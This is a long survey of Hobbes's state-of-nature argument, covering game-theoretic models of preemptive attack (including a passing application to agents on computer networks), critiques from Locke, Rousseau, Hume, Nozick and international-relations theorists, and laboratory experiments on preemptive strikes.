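People in a state of nature can talk, and another version of Baliga and Sjöström's model lets both players say "Hawk" or "Dove" before they act. Neither word changes the payoffs or commits the speaker to anything. For *C* below *d*, where the game without talk leads to general war, Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which the words carry information, even though everyone would like a peaceful opponent and so has a reason to say Dove.

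In this equilibrium, the players with the lowest costs say Dove and then attack. The next group, whom Baliga and Sjöström call fairly tough, say Hawk. Everyone else says Dove and keeps the peace if the opponent also says Dove. If exactly one player says Hawk, both attack. If both say Hawk, both keep the peace, because a committed attacker would have said Dove.

Fairly tough players say Hawk because doing so lets them know exactly what the opponent will do, which matters more to them than to other players. By identifying themselves, they stop fear from spreading. When both players say Dove, each knows that the opponent is either very tough or quite peaceable, and not someone in between who might attack out of fear. A peaceable player will accept the risk of facing a very tough opponent if such opponents are rare enough.

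Baliga and Sjöström proved that the chance of peace approaches certainty as *m* approaches zero. In the worked example with *C* = 2.5, their equations imply that about 21% of people say Dove and attack, 13% say Hawk, and 66% say Dove and mean it. Two people who meet then keep the peace about 46% of the time, whereas without messages they never do. In the best equilibrium of this kind, the chance of peace rises to about 74% if *m* is 0.01 and about 90% if *m* is 0.001, when only one person in 2,500 is a committed attacker. Talk helps a lot in the example, but it nearly removes the trap only when committed attackers are much rarer than 4%.

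Players can also ignore the messages, in which case everyone attacks as before. Baliga and Sjöström cite a model by Acharya and Ramsay in which communication may fail to defuse tension. In theory, then, these messages can bring peace but don't guarantee it. Experiments are needed to find out how much they help AI agents in practice.

Talk by a third party can make things worse. Suppose an extremist on A's side publicly says Hawk or Dove before A and B act. Everyone knows that he enjoys aggression, and he knows how reluctant A is to attack. In Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, he says Hawk only when this will make an otherwise peaceful A attack. B understands this and attacks too, unless B is someone who never attacks. A and B would both be better off if they could agree to ignore the extremist, but neither can safely ignore him alone, because each expects the other to react to him.

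The extremist's silence also alarms B, because it may mean that A was going to attack anyway. In the milder example, where *C* is 3.5, only 17% of people attack when there is no extremist. With an extremist, the same equations give B an 86% probability of attacking after a provocation and about 57% when the extremist says nothing provocative. A's probability of attacking rises to about 74%. The extremist causes these increases despite being a known troublemaker with no weapon and no secret information about B.

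Players who act for other people can have a further reason to attack. Baliga and Sjöström model leaders who need their citizens' support, and find the most conflict when a leader loses power only for staying peaceful while the opponent attacks. Such a leader is more aggressive than a dictator, who can ignore the citizens. A leader who also loses power for attacking a peaceful opponent tends to keep the peace when the opponent is peaceful, but reacts more strongly than a dictator when the opponent is hostile. A delegate might face the same incentives as the first kind of leader if its principal would replace it for being caught unprepared but never for attacking too soon.

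Agents able to read each other's code could perhaps prove both what weapons they have and what they intend, but the two kinds of proof have different effects on the risk of attack. Baliga and Sjöström consider a small country that may or may not have built a dangerous weapon, and a major power that may be either fearful or greedy. A fearful power attacks if it thinks the country is armed, and a greedy one attacks if it thinks the country is defenceless. If the country keeps secret whether it is armed, the chance that it is may be low enough to reassure a fearful power and high enough to deter a greedy one. Compulsory inspections would remove the doubt, and one type of power or the other would then attack. Inspections do help if everyone knows that the power is only fearful, because an unarmed country can then safely prove that it is unarmed by inviting the inspectors in.

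### Models made to fit Hobbes

Some philosophers have built models to follow Hobbes's text more closely. In *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, Moehler (2009) argues that before there is a sovereign, people mainly lack assurance. They would be willing to give up their rights if they could be sure that others would too. The Foole, who cheats whenever he benefits from it, becomes a problem only after people have set up a society, and the sovereign must then punish every betrayal without forgiveness.

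In Moehler's game, mutual cooperation is worth 4, cheating a cooperator 3, mutual defection 0 and being cheated −2. A person who expects cooperation with probability *r* gets 4*r* − 2(1 − *r*) by cooperating and 3*r* by defecting, so cooperating is better only if *r* is above two thirds. This explains why a reasonable person might defect, but it doesn't show that people will end up at war, because mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium.

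In *Unravelling into war*, Schaefer and Sohn (2021) make this criticism and add that people who can talk or move in turn have better chances than Moehler's game gives them. They also think he is wrong to leave out aggressive people, whom Hobbes plainly includes. They want a model in which war is provably the only equilibrium, without relying much on conquerors.

Hun Chung's 2015 model comes closer to this. People are either modest or dominators, and nobody knows which type they have met. According to Schaefer and Sohn, Chung proves that everyone attacks if there are enough dominators or if people value their own lives highly enough. Any fixed share of dominators is enough if the value of life can be raised without limit. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, raising the victim's loss *d* above *C* likewise makes everyone attack.

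Schaefer and Sohn object that Hobbes didn't think people value their lives without limit, and quote his remark that great pain can lead people to count death among the goods. They're right about Hobbes, but Chung's argument needs fewer dominators the more people fear death, so a strong but limited fear still supports much of its conclusion.

Peter Vanderschraaf doubts that people without a government could know enough about one another for this kind of proof to apply. His *War or peace?* (2006) gives moderates and dominators a variety of payoffs and lets them learn from experience whether to attack. In his computer simulations, even a tiny proportion of dominators eventually drives moderates to attack, while peace is stable if there are no dominators. This is a useful check on Baliga and Sjöström's result, because some bad experiences are enough to make Vanderschraaf's moderates dangerous,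 without ten steps of reasoning. How quickly war comes would then depend on how often people meet a dominator.

In Schaefer and Sohn's own model, people care about inequality as well as their personal gains. If both people cooperate, each gets $2, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the cooperator gets nothing. People who dislike inequality subtract a number α, their "modesty", from their own payoff for each dollar of difference between the two payoffs. A person whose α is at least one third will cooperate with somebody who is certain to cooperate. If the other person's cooperation is uncertain, they will cooperate only if its probability is at least 1/2 + 1/(6α).

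If α is spread evenly between one third and 1, everyone can cooperate. If the spread extends down to 0.2, one person in six will defect in any case, so nobody can expect more than 83% cooperation. People whose α is below 0.5 need more than that to cooperate, so they defect too, which leaves 62.5%. Even the most modest person, whose α is 1, requires about 67%, so nobody cooperates. Schaefer and Sohn prove that the same collapse follows even if the share of unconditional defectors is arbitrarily small. These defectors care too little about equality to turn down the extra dollar, but they needn't enjoy dominating anyone.

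The proof is correct, but its result again depends mostly on the even spread. If α ran from 0.2 to 2, everyone whose α was at least 0.5 would make up 83% of the population, which is exactly the rate of cooperation they require. A society with 7% unconditional defectors could then keep most of its cooperation. Schaefer and Sohn acknowledge that such mixed outcomes are possible and say that their result requires a population that isn't too altruistic. Hobbes's conclusion therefore depends on how many people are only just willing to trust one another, which he didn't measure.

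### When weapons deter and when they provoke

In the models so far, the damage from an attack is fixed, but people can acquire weapons. Chassang and Padro i Miquel distinguish between a predatory incentive to attack a peaceful opponent and a preemptive incentive to attack an aggressive one. If both sides know exactly how much peace is worth, peace is possible whenever neither has a predatory incentive, however much either would lose from a surprise attack.

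The economists then suppose that each side has a slightly inaccurate estimate of the value of peace. A side that thinks peace is worth keeping can't be sure that the other side agrees, so it has to consider what happens if the other side doesn't. Even when the errors are extremely small, peace between equals survives only if the sum of the two incentives is negative. In Schelling's assurance game the predatory incentive is −0.5 and the preemptive incentive is 0.5, so the sum is zero, exactly at the threshold. Moehler's payoffs give −1 and 2, which sum to 1, so by this test his players would fight.

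More weapons make war worse for both the attacker and the victim. The added damage to the attacker reduces the predatory incentive, which is the usual argument for deterrence. But the added damage to the victim increases the preemptive incentive, because each side has more to lose from being attacked first. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that the second effect can be larger for moderately powerful weapons, such as semi-automatic guns, whereas very destructive weapons, such as nuclear bombs, typically deter attack. This makes sense if a nuclear war would ruin both sides however it began, because striking first would then save very little.

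The model also casts doubt on Hobbes's view that equality makes people dangerous. An unequal pair can sometimes stay at peace where an equal pair would fight, because the stronger side has little to fear and the weaker side gains little by striking first. But inequality also tempts the stronger side to prey on the weaker, so the weaker side must still have enough weapons to make preying on it unattractive.

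An outside force that arrives late has a similarly mixed effect. If both sides know exactly what peace is worth, the promise of rescue makes war more likely, because the prospect of a long, painful conflict deters attack and rescue would shorten it. If they are unsure what peace is worth, the promise can make war less likely, because a surprise attack would be less disastrous for the victim. An enforcer that can't prevent the first attack may therefore still make people less afraid of it.

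### Attackers and helpers nobody has seen

In all these models the players know who else is in the game. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) drops this assumption. The paper starts from the "Dark Forest" argument, best known from a novel by Liu Cixin, that a civilisation should destroy any other it detects. Dam notes that the same decision can arise on open computer networks. An agent that has found a neighbour can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. Its only goal is to survive for as long as possible, and it can never be certain that no other agent is nearby.

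An unseen agent might attack the striker, help it, or deal with the dangerous neighbour itself. What it does may also depend on what it has just seen. Suppose that striking would be better than doing neither if no unseen agent acted, by a margin of *g* extra periods of expected survival. Dam proves that striking remains better, whatever else the agent believes, only while it puts the probability that an unseen agent will act at or below

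*g*/(*g* + *a*(*n* − 1)).

Here *a* is the chance of surviving a period without an attack, and *n* is the number of periods after the first. The term *a*(*n* − 1) is the most the striker could lose by striking if unseen agents punish the strike and reward restraint. This term is always larger than *g*, so the threshold is always below one half.

Dam's worked example strongly favours striking. The neighbour is certain to attack in every later period, and each attack has a 99% chance of success. The agent's own strike has a 90% chance of success, *a* is 0.9, and there are two later periods. If no other agents are present, an agent that strikes can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 of the three periods, compared with 1.91 if it doesn't strike. The difference is 0.722, so the threshold is 0.722/(0.722 + 0.9), or about 0.445. The threshold falls to 0.398 with six later periods and 0.039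 with two hundred, because unseen agents have longer to respond.

If the probability is above the threshold, some possible belief about the unseen agents would favour an alternative to striking. That belief may be far-fetched, so the result doesn't show that the agent should hold back. In the proof, the unseen agents are almost certain to help an agent that holds back and to attack one that strikes. If they can't help, the threshold in the worked case rises from 0.445 to 0.471. Slow responses raise the threshold more. With six later periods, it is 0.768 if no response can arrive before the fifth. The result doesn't apply to an agent that knows every alternative to striking will destroy it.

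Dam's theorem therefore limits what anyone can conclude from the neighbour alone, including any conclusion in favour of cooperation. Over sixty later periods with a partner known to return cooperation, the threshold for collaborating instead of doing neither is 0.459. Unseen agents also do not always make restraint safer. In another of Dam's examples, a strike reveals the striker to a weak attacker. Because the weak attacker gets there first, the striker may already be gone, so a strong attacker goes elsewhere. On average, the striker is still there at the start of 4.87 of seven periods, compared with 1.97 if it had done nothing.

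## Political theorists on whether peace needs a sovereign

In the formal models, peace is possible without a ruler if committed attackers are rare enough or penalties are reliable enough. Political theorists have reached similar conclusions through other arguments since Hobbes's time. Some deny that people without a ruler would be at war. Others think they might be, but argue that something other than a sovereign could help them.

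### Locke's missing judge

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke distinguishes the state of nature from the state of war, which he says some men have confused. He holds that people are in a state of nature whenever they have no common judge with authority over them, but are in a state of war only when someone uses force without right or has a settled plan to use it. A robber who attacks a traveller in London is therefore at war with him, even though a court is nearby. A Swiss and an Indian who strike a bargain in the American woods are at peace, and the bargain binds them both, though no court could enforce it.

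Besides disagreeing over a word, Locke and Hobbes disagree about what people may do where there is no government. Locke thinks that even there, reason forbids people to harm one another's life, liberty or possessions, and that everyone may punish those who do. The punishment should be just severe enough to repair the damage and leave the offender worse off than if he had not committed the crime. Locke therefore rejects Hobbes's view that people may do whatever they judge necessary to survive. In Locke's view, a person may kill someone who has a settled plan to kill him, but he may not subdue a neighbour who has planned nothing, because any attempt to get another person into one's absolute power is an act of war. By this rule, much of what Hobbes calls anticipation is aggression.

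Locke nevertheless thinks that people have good reason to leave the state of nature, because it lacks a settled law, an impartial judge and the power to carry out sentences. People judge their own cases with too much heat and are careless about other people's. Fights also last longer, because the victim has no court to appeal to once the blows have stopped. He therefore keeps the right to destroy the aggressor until the aggressor offers peace and makes amends.

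A Hobbesian can reply that Locke concedes most of what Hobbes's argument needs. Locke says that without a judge the smallest difference is apt to end in war, and that the state of nature is "full of fears and continual dangers" because most people aren't strict about justice. Hobbes also defines war so broadly that much of Locke's uneasy peace would count as war.

Letting everyone punish also gives people something new to fear. Suppose a farmer takes back a horse by force and says that his neighbour stole it. The neighbour says he bought it at a fair. Even if everyone is honest, a passer-by who believes the neighbour may punish the farmer, and the farmer's brother, who believes the farmer, may then punish the passer-by.

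How serious this is depends on how reliably Locke's volunteers punish the right person. In the worked example where everyone attacks if there is no enforcer, a medium-sized penalty left both general peace and general war as equilibria. Volunteers who are sometimes absent, mistaken or outmatched probably can't do much better than that. If so, Locke is right that people without a ruler needn't be at war, but Hobbes is right that they can't count on peace. Even then, if they lack a judge, it isn't obvious that they need a sovereign.

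### Rousseau and the passions society teaches

In his 1754 *Discourse on the Origin and the Foundations of Inequality Among Men*, Jean-Jacques Rousseau objects to Hobbes's picture of human beings. He writes that philosophers had all felt the need to go back to the state of nature, but none had got there. They had described the people around them, only without a government. Rousseau argues that Hobbes wrongly counted among a savage's needs the satisfaction of many passions that only society produces. Without those passions, he argues, people could look after themselves with little harm to others, and the state of nature would be the condition best suited to peace.

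Rousseau's natural human wanders alone in a forest, finds enough to eat and feels pity for other creatures in pain. He has no reputation to defend because he hardly ever meets the same person twice. Vanity begins when families settle near one another and gather to sing and dance, since the best dancer gets the most attention and the others notice. Farming and metalwork then bring property, which divides people into rich and poor. Rousseau describes a general state of war only at this stage. The rich end it by persuading everyone else to accept laws that protect the property of the rich.

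This weakens Hobbes's argument less than it seems to. Hobbes himself says that the war of all against all was never general over the whole world, and he asks readers to consider how people live when a peaceful government collapses into civil war. Those people still have property, grudges, neighbours and perhaps weapons, so they don't return to the forest Rousseau describes. Rousseau also places the war after property and before government, as Hobbes's argument requires.

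The solitary savage lives peacefully because of his circumstances as well as his character. He can run away from a quarrel, and he will probably never see the other person again. If two such people had to share a small valley and each could kill the other in his sleep, they might become afraid even if neither was vain.

Rousseau is more convincing if we read him as saying that the amount of rivalry can change. The Canadian political theorist C. B. Macpherson made the idea more specific in 1962, when he argued that Hobbes's people behave like competitors in a market society. If upbringing and institutions affect how many people want to dominate others, they also affect how far fear can spread from those few to everyone else. The war of all against all would then be less of a permanent fact about human beings, though this doesn't help anyone who has to live among people as they are now.

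### Conventions and repeated dealings

David Hume thought that people could learn to keep the peace through practice. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he describes two men who row a boat together without having promised each other anything. Each pulls his oar because the other does. Hume thought rules of property develop the same way, slowly, as people find again and again that they lose by breaking them. People who deal with one another repeatedly also learn to do favours for those they don't much like, because they expect favours in return.

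The boat is an easy case because a rower gains little by stopping, whereas a thief gains by stealing. In *Anarchy and Cooperation* (1976), Michael Taylor therefore asked whether people would cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma if they played it repeatedly.

The payoffs from the householder's prisoner's dilemma can show how this might work. Suppose two neighbours get 1 each whenever they leave each other alone. A neighbour who raids a peaceful one gets 1.5, and each gets 0 if both raid. Each keeps the peace until the other raids, and then raids for ever. If δ is the chance that they will meet again after any given meeting, lasting peace is worth

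1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

A raid brings 1.5 once and nothing afterwards, so keeping the peace is at least as good when δ, the chance of another meeting, is at least one third. This condition isn't demanding, but it assumes that the victim always knows who raided him. If he finds out only with probability *v*, and otherwise carries on as before, δ must be at least 1/(1 + 2*v*). With a 10% chance of being found out, a raider is deterred only if δ is at least 83%.

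Peace by convention is also harder to keep in large groups. Hume says that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, because each can see that the project will fail if he doesn't do his share, but a thousand people can't, because each tries to leave the work to the rest. In a large group, nobody can punish one shirker by refusing to cooperate without also hurting everyone who did their part. Hume concludes that large societies need government, though small ones can do without it for a long time. Peace by convention therefore requires a small number of parties who expect to deal with each other for a long time and can see what the others do.

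Taylor was less willing to rely on the state. He argued that governments weaken the habits of voluntary cooperation, so that people need government more the longer they have it. If so, the violence that follows a state's collapse, which Hobbes took as evidence for the state, might partly result from the state having weakened those habits. But this is hard to distinguish from the simpler explanation that people turn violent because the police have gone.

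In his reply to the Foole, Hobbes allows that some cooperation is possible without a ruler. *The Enduring Importance of Hobbes in the Study of IR*, published by E-International Relations, concludes from this that peace is attainable in a state of nature and that the usual reading of Hobbes fails. This goes too far, because Hobbes is defending only good faith among allies, and such good faith may make a group more dangerous to its neighbours.

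The best Hobbesian reply to Hume and Taylor is Piirimäe's point that the victim of a first betrayal may not survive it. Suppose a raider kills his neighbour, gets 1.5 that day and then lives alone in safety, which is worth 1 a day to him, the same as peace. Attack is then worth 0.5 more than peace, whatever the value of δ. If he also keeps the neighbour's land and gains something from it every day, a longer future makes attack more attractive. Only other people can punish him, and to do so they have to find out what he did and be willing to confront a killer.

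I think this answer succeeds against any purely two-sided version of the argument.

However, this reply leaves open two other ways to keep the peace. Bystanders could agree in advance to punish killers, or people could build defences good enough that a first blow is seldom decisive.

### Foxes and lions

Locke's other objection is that an absolute ruler and his subjects are still in a state of nature with each other, because they have no common judge. The subjects are worse off than before, because they have given up the means of defending themselves. Locke says that people who accept such a ruler take care to avoid harm from polecats and foxes, but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions". He argues that it is worse to be exposed to one man who commands 100,000 others than to 100,000 separate men, since nobody can be sure that the commander's intentions are any better than other men's.

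Locke is applying Hobbes's own premise that no one can be sure of another person's intentions to kings as well as neighbours.

A Hobbesian should answer that the likelihood of attack matters as well as the attacker's strength. If one man in a thousand is a killer, 100,000 men include about a hundred killers, while a ruler picked from them at random would be harmless 999 times in 1,000. The real odds are worse, because ambitious people are more likely to become rulers. The choice is still between a frequent danger that a person can sometimes fight off and a rarer one that he can't. Hobbes adds in chapter 20 of *Leviathan* that anyone who wants to limit the sovereign needs a greater power to do it, and will then have to fear that power.

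In *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), Jean Hampton points to a limit on the sovereign that requires no greater ruler, namely the rights that Hobbes lets subjects keep. According to chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, a condemned man may resist his executioners even if his sentence is just. A conscript may in many cases refuse to fight if he sends a capable substitute. Rebels who expect to be executed may go on defending one another, even though their revolt was unjust. Subjects owe obedience only while the sovereign can protect them.

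Each subject therefore has to judge whether obedience is still keeping him alive. Hampton concludes that the sovereign holds power only as long as enough subjects think he should. On her account, they have lent him their power and can take it back, so he isn't absolute. She thinks this defeats Hobbes's whole case for absolute sovereignty, because people who care most about their own survival can't create the kind of ruler Hobbes says they need.

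Hobbes's reply is that scattered resistance does not limit the sovereign. A condemned man may struggle, but his neighbours have no right to help him, and without their help he will die. This reply is sound as far as it goes, but it makes the sovereign's power depend on his subjects not acting together. Hobbes came close to admitting this in *Behemoth*, his history of the civil war, where he says that the power of the mighty has no foundation except the opinion and belief of the people.

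If subjects can coordinate on obeying one man, they may also be able to coordinate on obeying him within limits. Coordinating on limits is harder, since "obey the king" is clearer than "obey the king unless his taxes are unlawful", and people may disagree about which taxes are lawful. But some limits are much clearer, such as a fixed date for the ruler to leave office.

### A lesser power

Other philosophers accept that people need protection and ask how little power would provide it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick starts from Locke's state of nature and supposes that people hire agencies to protect them. Eventually, two agencies disagree about who is right in a quarrel between their clients. If they fight and one usually wins, the loser's clients switch to the winner. If each wins near its own headquarters, clients move or switch until each agency has its own territory.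 If they are evenly matched, they agree to obey a third party's verdicts to avoid more expensive battles. In every case, almost everyone in an area ends up under one system for judging disputes.

Nozick calls the result a dominant protection agency. It stops outsiders from punishing its clients by unreliable methods, and compensates those outsiders by protecting them too. It then becomes a minimal state, although nobody set out to create one. It guards against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts, but has no authority over religion or books. Nozick also restricts what fear can justify. Nobody may forbid an action that would cause harm only if the person later decided to do wrong. Growing stronger is usually such an action, so the rule forbids many preventive attacks.

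Hobbes would ask what keeps Nozick's protection agency minimal once no one can defeat it. Nozick answers that the agency has only the rights its clients could give it, but an agency that no one can defeat could ignore that limit. Nozick does show that a monopoly on force can arise without anyone granting unlimited authority, so Hobbes needs a separate argument for the rest of the sovereign's powers.

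Gregory Kavka examined that argument in *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986). He agreed that people in a state of nature would want a state, but thought they would choose a limited one. Hobbes had argued that a limited ruler is never the real sovereign. The kings of Sparta led its armies, but magistrates called ephors could limit them, so Hobbes placed sovereignty with the ephors. Kavka replied that different bodies can have the last word on different subjects. A court might decide who is guilty and an assembly might set taxes, with neither able to do the other's work and citizens supporting both.

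Such bodies can disagree about where one's responsibilities end and the other's begin, and a Hobbesian can point to the American Civil War, where a divided constitution failed to settle who had final authority. This shows that divided power is risky, but Hobbes's argument requires it to be riskier than undivided power. That depends on how often each kind of government breaks down or turns on its people.

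In *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013), Michael Huemer proposes replacing the state with competing security agencies that take their disputes to private arbitrators. A government can tax people to pay for a war, but an agency would have to raise its fees, and its customers could leave for a more peaceful rival. Its guards would also want higher pay for fighting than for patrolling. Unlike Hobbes, Huemer thinks equality encourages peace. If anyone can kill anyone, attacking people is dangerous and sensible people avoid it, whereas a state creates the kind of inequality that makes predation safe.

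The expense of war is a good reason to keep the peace if both sides expect a long war. An agency that could disable its rival overnight would spend little on the war, and the rival's customers would have no other agency to turn to. Huemer's point about equality has the same weakness, because it assumes that the victim can fight back.

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 1992 that agencies must be able to act together to deal with a rogue agency, for instance by refusing to honour its verdicts, but that agencies able to do this can also shut out honest newcomers and fix prices. At that point they have become a government. Bryan Caplan and Edward Stringham replied in 2003 that agencies benefit from using common rules for disputes, as firms do from common technical standards, whereas each member of a price-fixing ring gains by secretly undercutting the rest. Their reply is fair about prices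 but less reassuring about force, because a group strong enough to crush any rogue may also be strong enough to crush a member that undercuts it.

### Why Hobbes left kings without a sovereign

Hobbes thought that kings had always lived in a state of nature with one another, yet he never proposed a sovereign over them. He compared them to gladiators, with "their weapons pointing, and their eyes fixed on one another", and listed their forts, garrisons, frontier guns and spies. In his view, they had no judge but their own consciences, and this didn't make them peaceful. He wrote that they seized territory on any pretence of danger, and he counted the appetite for conquest among the diseases of a state.

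Hobbes argues that hostility between kings doesn't cause the misery that individuals suffer without a government, because kings protect their subjects' work by standing guard. A farmer can plough while soldiers watch the border, which he couldn't do if he had to keep watch himself.

This is a large concession, because it means that armed parties who distrust each other can live tolerably without a common power over them. Whether people need a sovereign then depends on how much their insecurity harms them. Hobbes thought the harm was ruinous for individuals but acceptable for kings.

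Hedley Bull, a theorist of international relations, developed the comparison in a 1966 essay and in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). He borrowed the philosopher Spinoza's point that a person has to sleep, falls ill and grows old, while a state can keep watch all the time. Conquering a state usually takes a long campaign, so its government has time to respond. States are also very unequal, and a great power has little to fear from most of the others. Bull thought states form a society of sorts, with diplomacy, treaties and trade, although nobody governs it.

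In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), Charles Beitz argued that for states to resemble Hobbes's individuals, they would have to be the only important actors, have roughly equal power, run their affairs independently and have no reliable expectation that others will keep to common rules. He argued that none of these conditions holds. The failure of equality matters most to Hobbes's argument, because a weak state such as Luxembourg can't destroy the United States the way a weak person can kill a strong one who is asleep.

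| | Individuals in Hobbes's account | States, according to his critics |
|---|---|---|
| **Can the weakest destroy the strongest?** | Yes, by stealth or with allies | Usually not |
| **Can one blow be decisive?** | Yes | Rarely |
| **Can they always be on guard?** | No | Yes |
| **Can they work while on guard?** | Hardly | Yes |

The article in E-International Relations accepts that nations are less vulnerable than people, but argues that they should still feel some of the same fear. Governments plan as though the nation were a single being that had to survive, and no one can guarantee them help. The United Nations, for instance, sent no force to prevent the Rwandan genocide even though Roméo Dallaire had warned of it for months. A government may therefore keep an army for the same reason a householder buys insurance. This explains why nearly every country that can field an army has one,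 but not why a country would attack. Unlike insurance, an army may also threaten others.

David Gauthier pointed out in 1969 that nuclear weapons had made the states that held them equal in the way Hobbes thought individuals were, since each could destroy the others. Kavka later asked whether these states had the same reason as individuals to accept a common government. Unlike individuals, though, states may be able to retaliate after being hit, for example with missiles on submarines. If each side can do this, neither gains much by striking first, so they can be as vulnerable as individuals without having the same reason to attack.

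James Fearon's 2018 article *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* calculates the cost of having no ruler. In his model, states choose how much to arm as well as whether to attack. They can remain at peace, but they have to pay for the arms that deter attack. They would save money if both disarmed, but a state with a nearly unarmed rival could build up its forces, win outright and never face retaliation. The threat of ending cooperation therefore can't deter as much as Taylor wanted it to.

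A much simpler calculation than Fearon's shows what the burden depends on. Suppose that each of two states values its own territory at 1 and would value ruling the other's at *g*. A war costs the attacker 0.2, and a state's chance of winning equals its share of all the arms. Each normally has arms costing *m*. A state that secretly builds up to *x* and attacks can expect

(1 + *g*) × *x*/(*x* + *m*) − 0.2 − *x*,

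compared with 1 − *m* if it stays at peace. If *g* is 0.5, the attacker's best choice of *x* is no better than peace once *m* is about 0.02, so each state has to spend about 2% of what its territory is worth. If *g* is 0.9, each has to spend about 11%. If *g* is 0.2 or less, conquest isn't worth the cost of the war and neither needs any arms.

These percentages are also the most that a world sovereign could save either state, before counting the sovereign's own expenses and the danger that it would turn on them. Two governments that gain little from conquering each other could reasonably keep paying for their own guards. If good locks and reliable neighbours meant that individuals lost little by living without a sovereign, Hobbes's reason for leaving kings without one would apply to them too.

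Rousseau's objection and Locke's distinction between the state of nature and the state of war challenge the step from fear to war. Bull and Beitz also challenge that step, but only for states. Hume and Taylor challenge it for small groups whose members survive one another's betrayals, and they also offer such groups a remedy that needs no ruler. The other arguments challenge the step from war to a sovereign. Locke's lions and Hampton's resisting subjects count against an absolute ruler, and Nozick, Kavka and Huemer propose something weaker. Hobbes's own treatment of kings also counts against this step, because he says that kings are always at war but doesn't ask for anyone to rule them.

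## Laboratory experiments on people who can strike first

Economists and psychologists have tested Hobbes's claims on a small scale by giving volunteers money and a way to destroy one another's money. If attackers profit, they could be acting from greed or from fear. In the most useful experiments, attackers therefore pay for every attack and win no money from it, which leaves fear and spite as the likely motives. In some of these experiments, researchers then remove the reason for fear and check whether the attacks stop.

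### Attacks that win nothing

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) introduced a game of this kind, and a follow-up, *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), gives the original payoffs and results. Two strangers at separate computers each have 1,500 yen and one minute in which they can press a button. If neither presses it, both keep their money. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen, and the other person loses 1,000 yen and can no longer strike back. The attacker ends up with 1,400 yen, which is less than if neither had pressed, but the victim ends up with only 500.

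Almost half of the players pressed the button, nearly all of them within the first second. In another version, only one player in each pair could press it, so that player had nothing to fear from the other. Only one of the 26 people in that position pressed it. With so few people, the true rate could be as high as 20%, but that is still far below half. Spite could have led people to attack in either version, but far fewer did when they had nothing to fear, so most of the attacks in the first version probably came from fear.

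Attacking was reasonable only if the opponent was likely enough to press. Suppose that when both people press, each has an even chance of being first. If the opponent presses with probability *q*, pressing is worth 1,400 − 450*q* yen on average and waiting is worth 1,500 − 1,000*q*, so pressing is better once *q* is above about 18%. *The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic's thesis on these experiments, says that players had no reasonable expectation that the other person would want to attack. By this calculation they did have good reason to expect an attack, though only because so many other people were thinking the same way.

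The 2017 follow-up lowered the stakes. Each of 176 students at Hokkaido University had 1,000 yen, about $9, and a victim lost 500 yen. Only 19.3% attacked. With these payoffs, pressing is better only if *q* is above one third. The group was below that tipping point, so attackers lost money on average, whereas the first group had been above the tipping point under nearly the same rules. Men attacked more often than women (30% against 5%). The follow-up confirms that some people attack without any prospect of gain, but because everyone could strike, it doesn't repeat the earlier test separating fear from spite.

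Both papers also tested whether people attack outsiders more readily. In the follow-up, the students first chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky and were told which painter's group they belonged to. They attacked members of their own group and the other group at exactly the same rate. Real nationalities can matter more. In *War or peace?*, a 2017 study of great-power rivalry unrelated to Vanderschraaf's paper of the same name, Americans struck Chinese opponents less often after seeing favourable news coverage of US-Chinese economic ties. Unfavourable coverage made them angrier and more likely to strike. The participants also said they would be unlikely to attack someone who couldn't attack them, but the question was hypothetical and this answer made them look good.

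Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk (2016) found in *What makes people go to war?* that the wish to protect their own group led people to attack another group first if it posed a potential threat. Removing the threat led to full peace, whereas people attacking out of greed or hatred would have had no reason to stop.

Fear explains some results less well. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) found that the attack rate was highest when a group of three faced one person. They had expected people to attack most when facing a group of three, since groups seem more threatening. One explanation they discuss is that the imbalance in how effective each side's attack would be was itself threatening. Three people together may also be less reluctant to hurt one person.

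### Arms races

In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) let the threat last for many rounds. Two players build up earnings, and in any round one can "deactivate" the other. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns much less from then on and can't retaliate. The attacker gains no money. Abbink and de Haan ran four versions to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. They found a strong fear of pure nastiness, but no pure nastiness itself. In Hobbes's terms, the suspicion that some people might be conquerors had the same effect as actual conquerors would have had. There was much less hostility where the players trusted each other.

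*Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports that as many as 80% of players struck in that game. In the paper's experiment, 228 students at Monash University in Australia played a version with weapons. A player earns between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 in each of twelve rounds and can buy one "rocket" a round for AU$1. A strike costs AU$1.50. It succeeds if the attacker has more rockets than the other player, destroys both players if they have the same number, and destroys only the attacker if the attacker has fewer. A destroyed player loses all past earnings and 90% of future ones.

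| Version | Pairs | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|---|
| Players see each other's rockets | 29 | 13 (45%) |
| Players can't see each other's rockets | 29 | 3 (10%) |
| Rockets visible, one player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Same head start, but players can also trade | 26 | 7 (27%) |

In the first version, one player got ahead in 17 pairs. Thirteen of those 17 leaders struck, nine of them immediately. But a player who is ahead is safe for that round, because an opponent with fewer rockets can't win by attacking. These attacks were preventive, since the danger to the leader was being overtaken later. A strike took nothing from the victim, but it saved the leader from having to buy more rockets. Someone who struck in the second round might save around AU$10 if the opponent would otherwise have kept arming, though this gain matters only to a player who expects trouble.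 Three players struck in the last round, when there were no later rounds to worry about, which looks more like spite.

In this experiment, uncertainty about the other side's strength kept the peace, because a player who attacked without knowing that strength might destroy himself. Hobbes thought such uncertainty made war more likely. One of the three strikes in the hidden version was an admitted mistake. The peace was still expensive, because players spent over AU$7 each on rockets whether or not their opponents could see the rockets.

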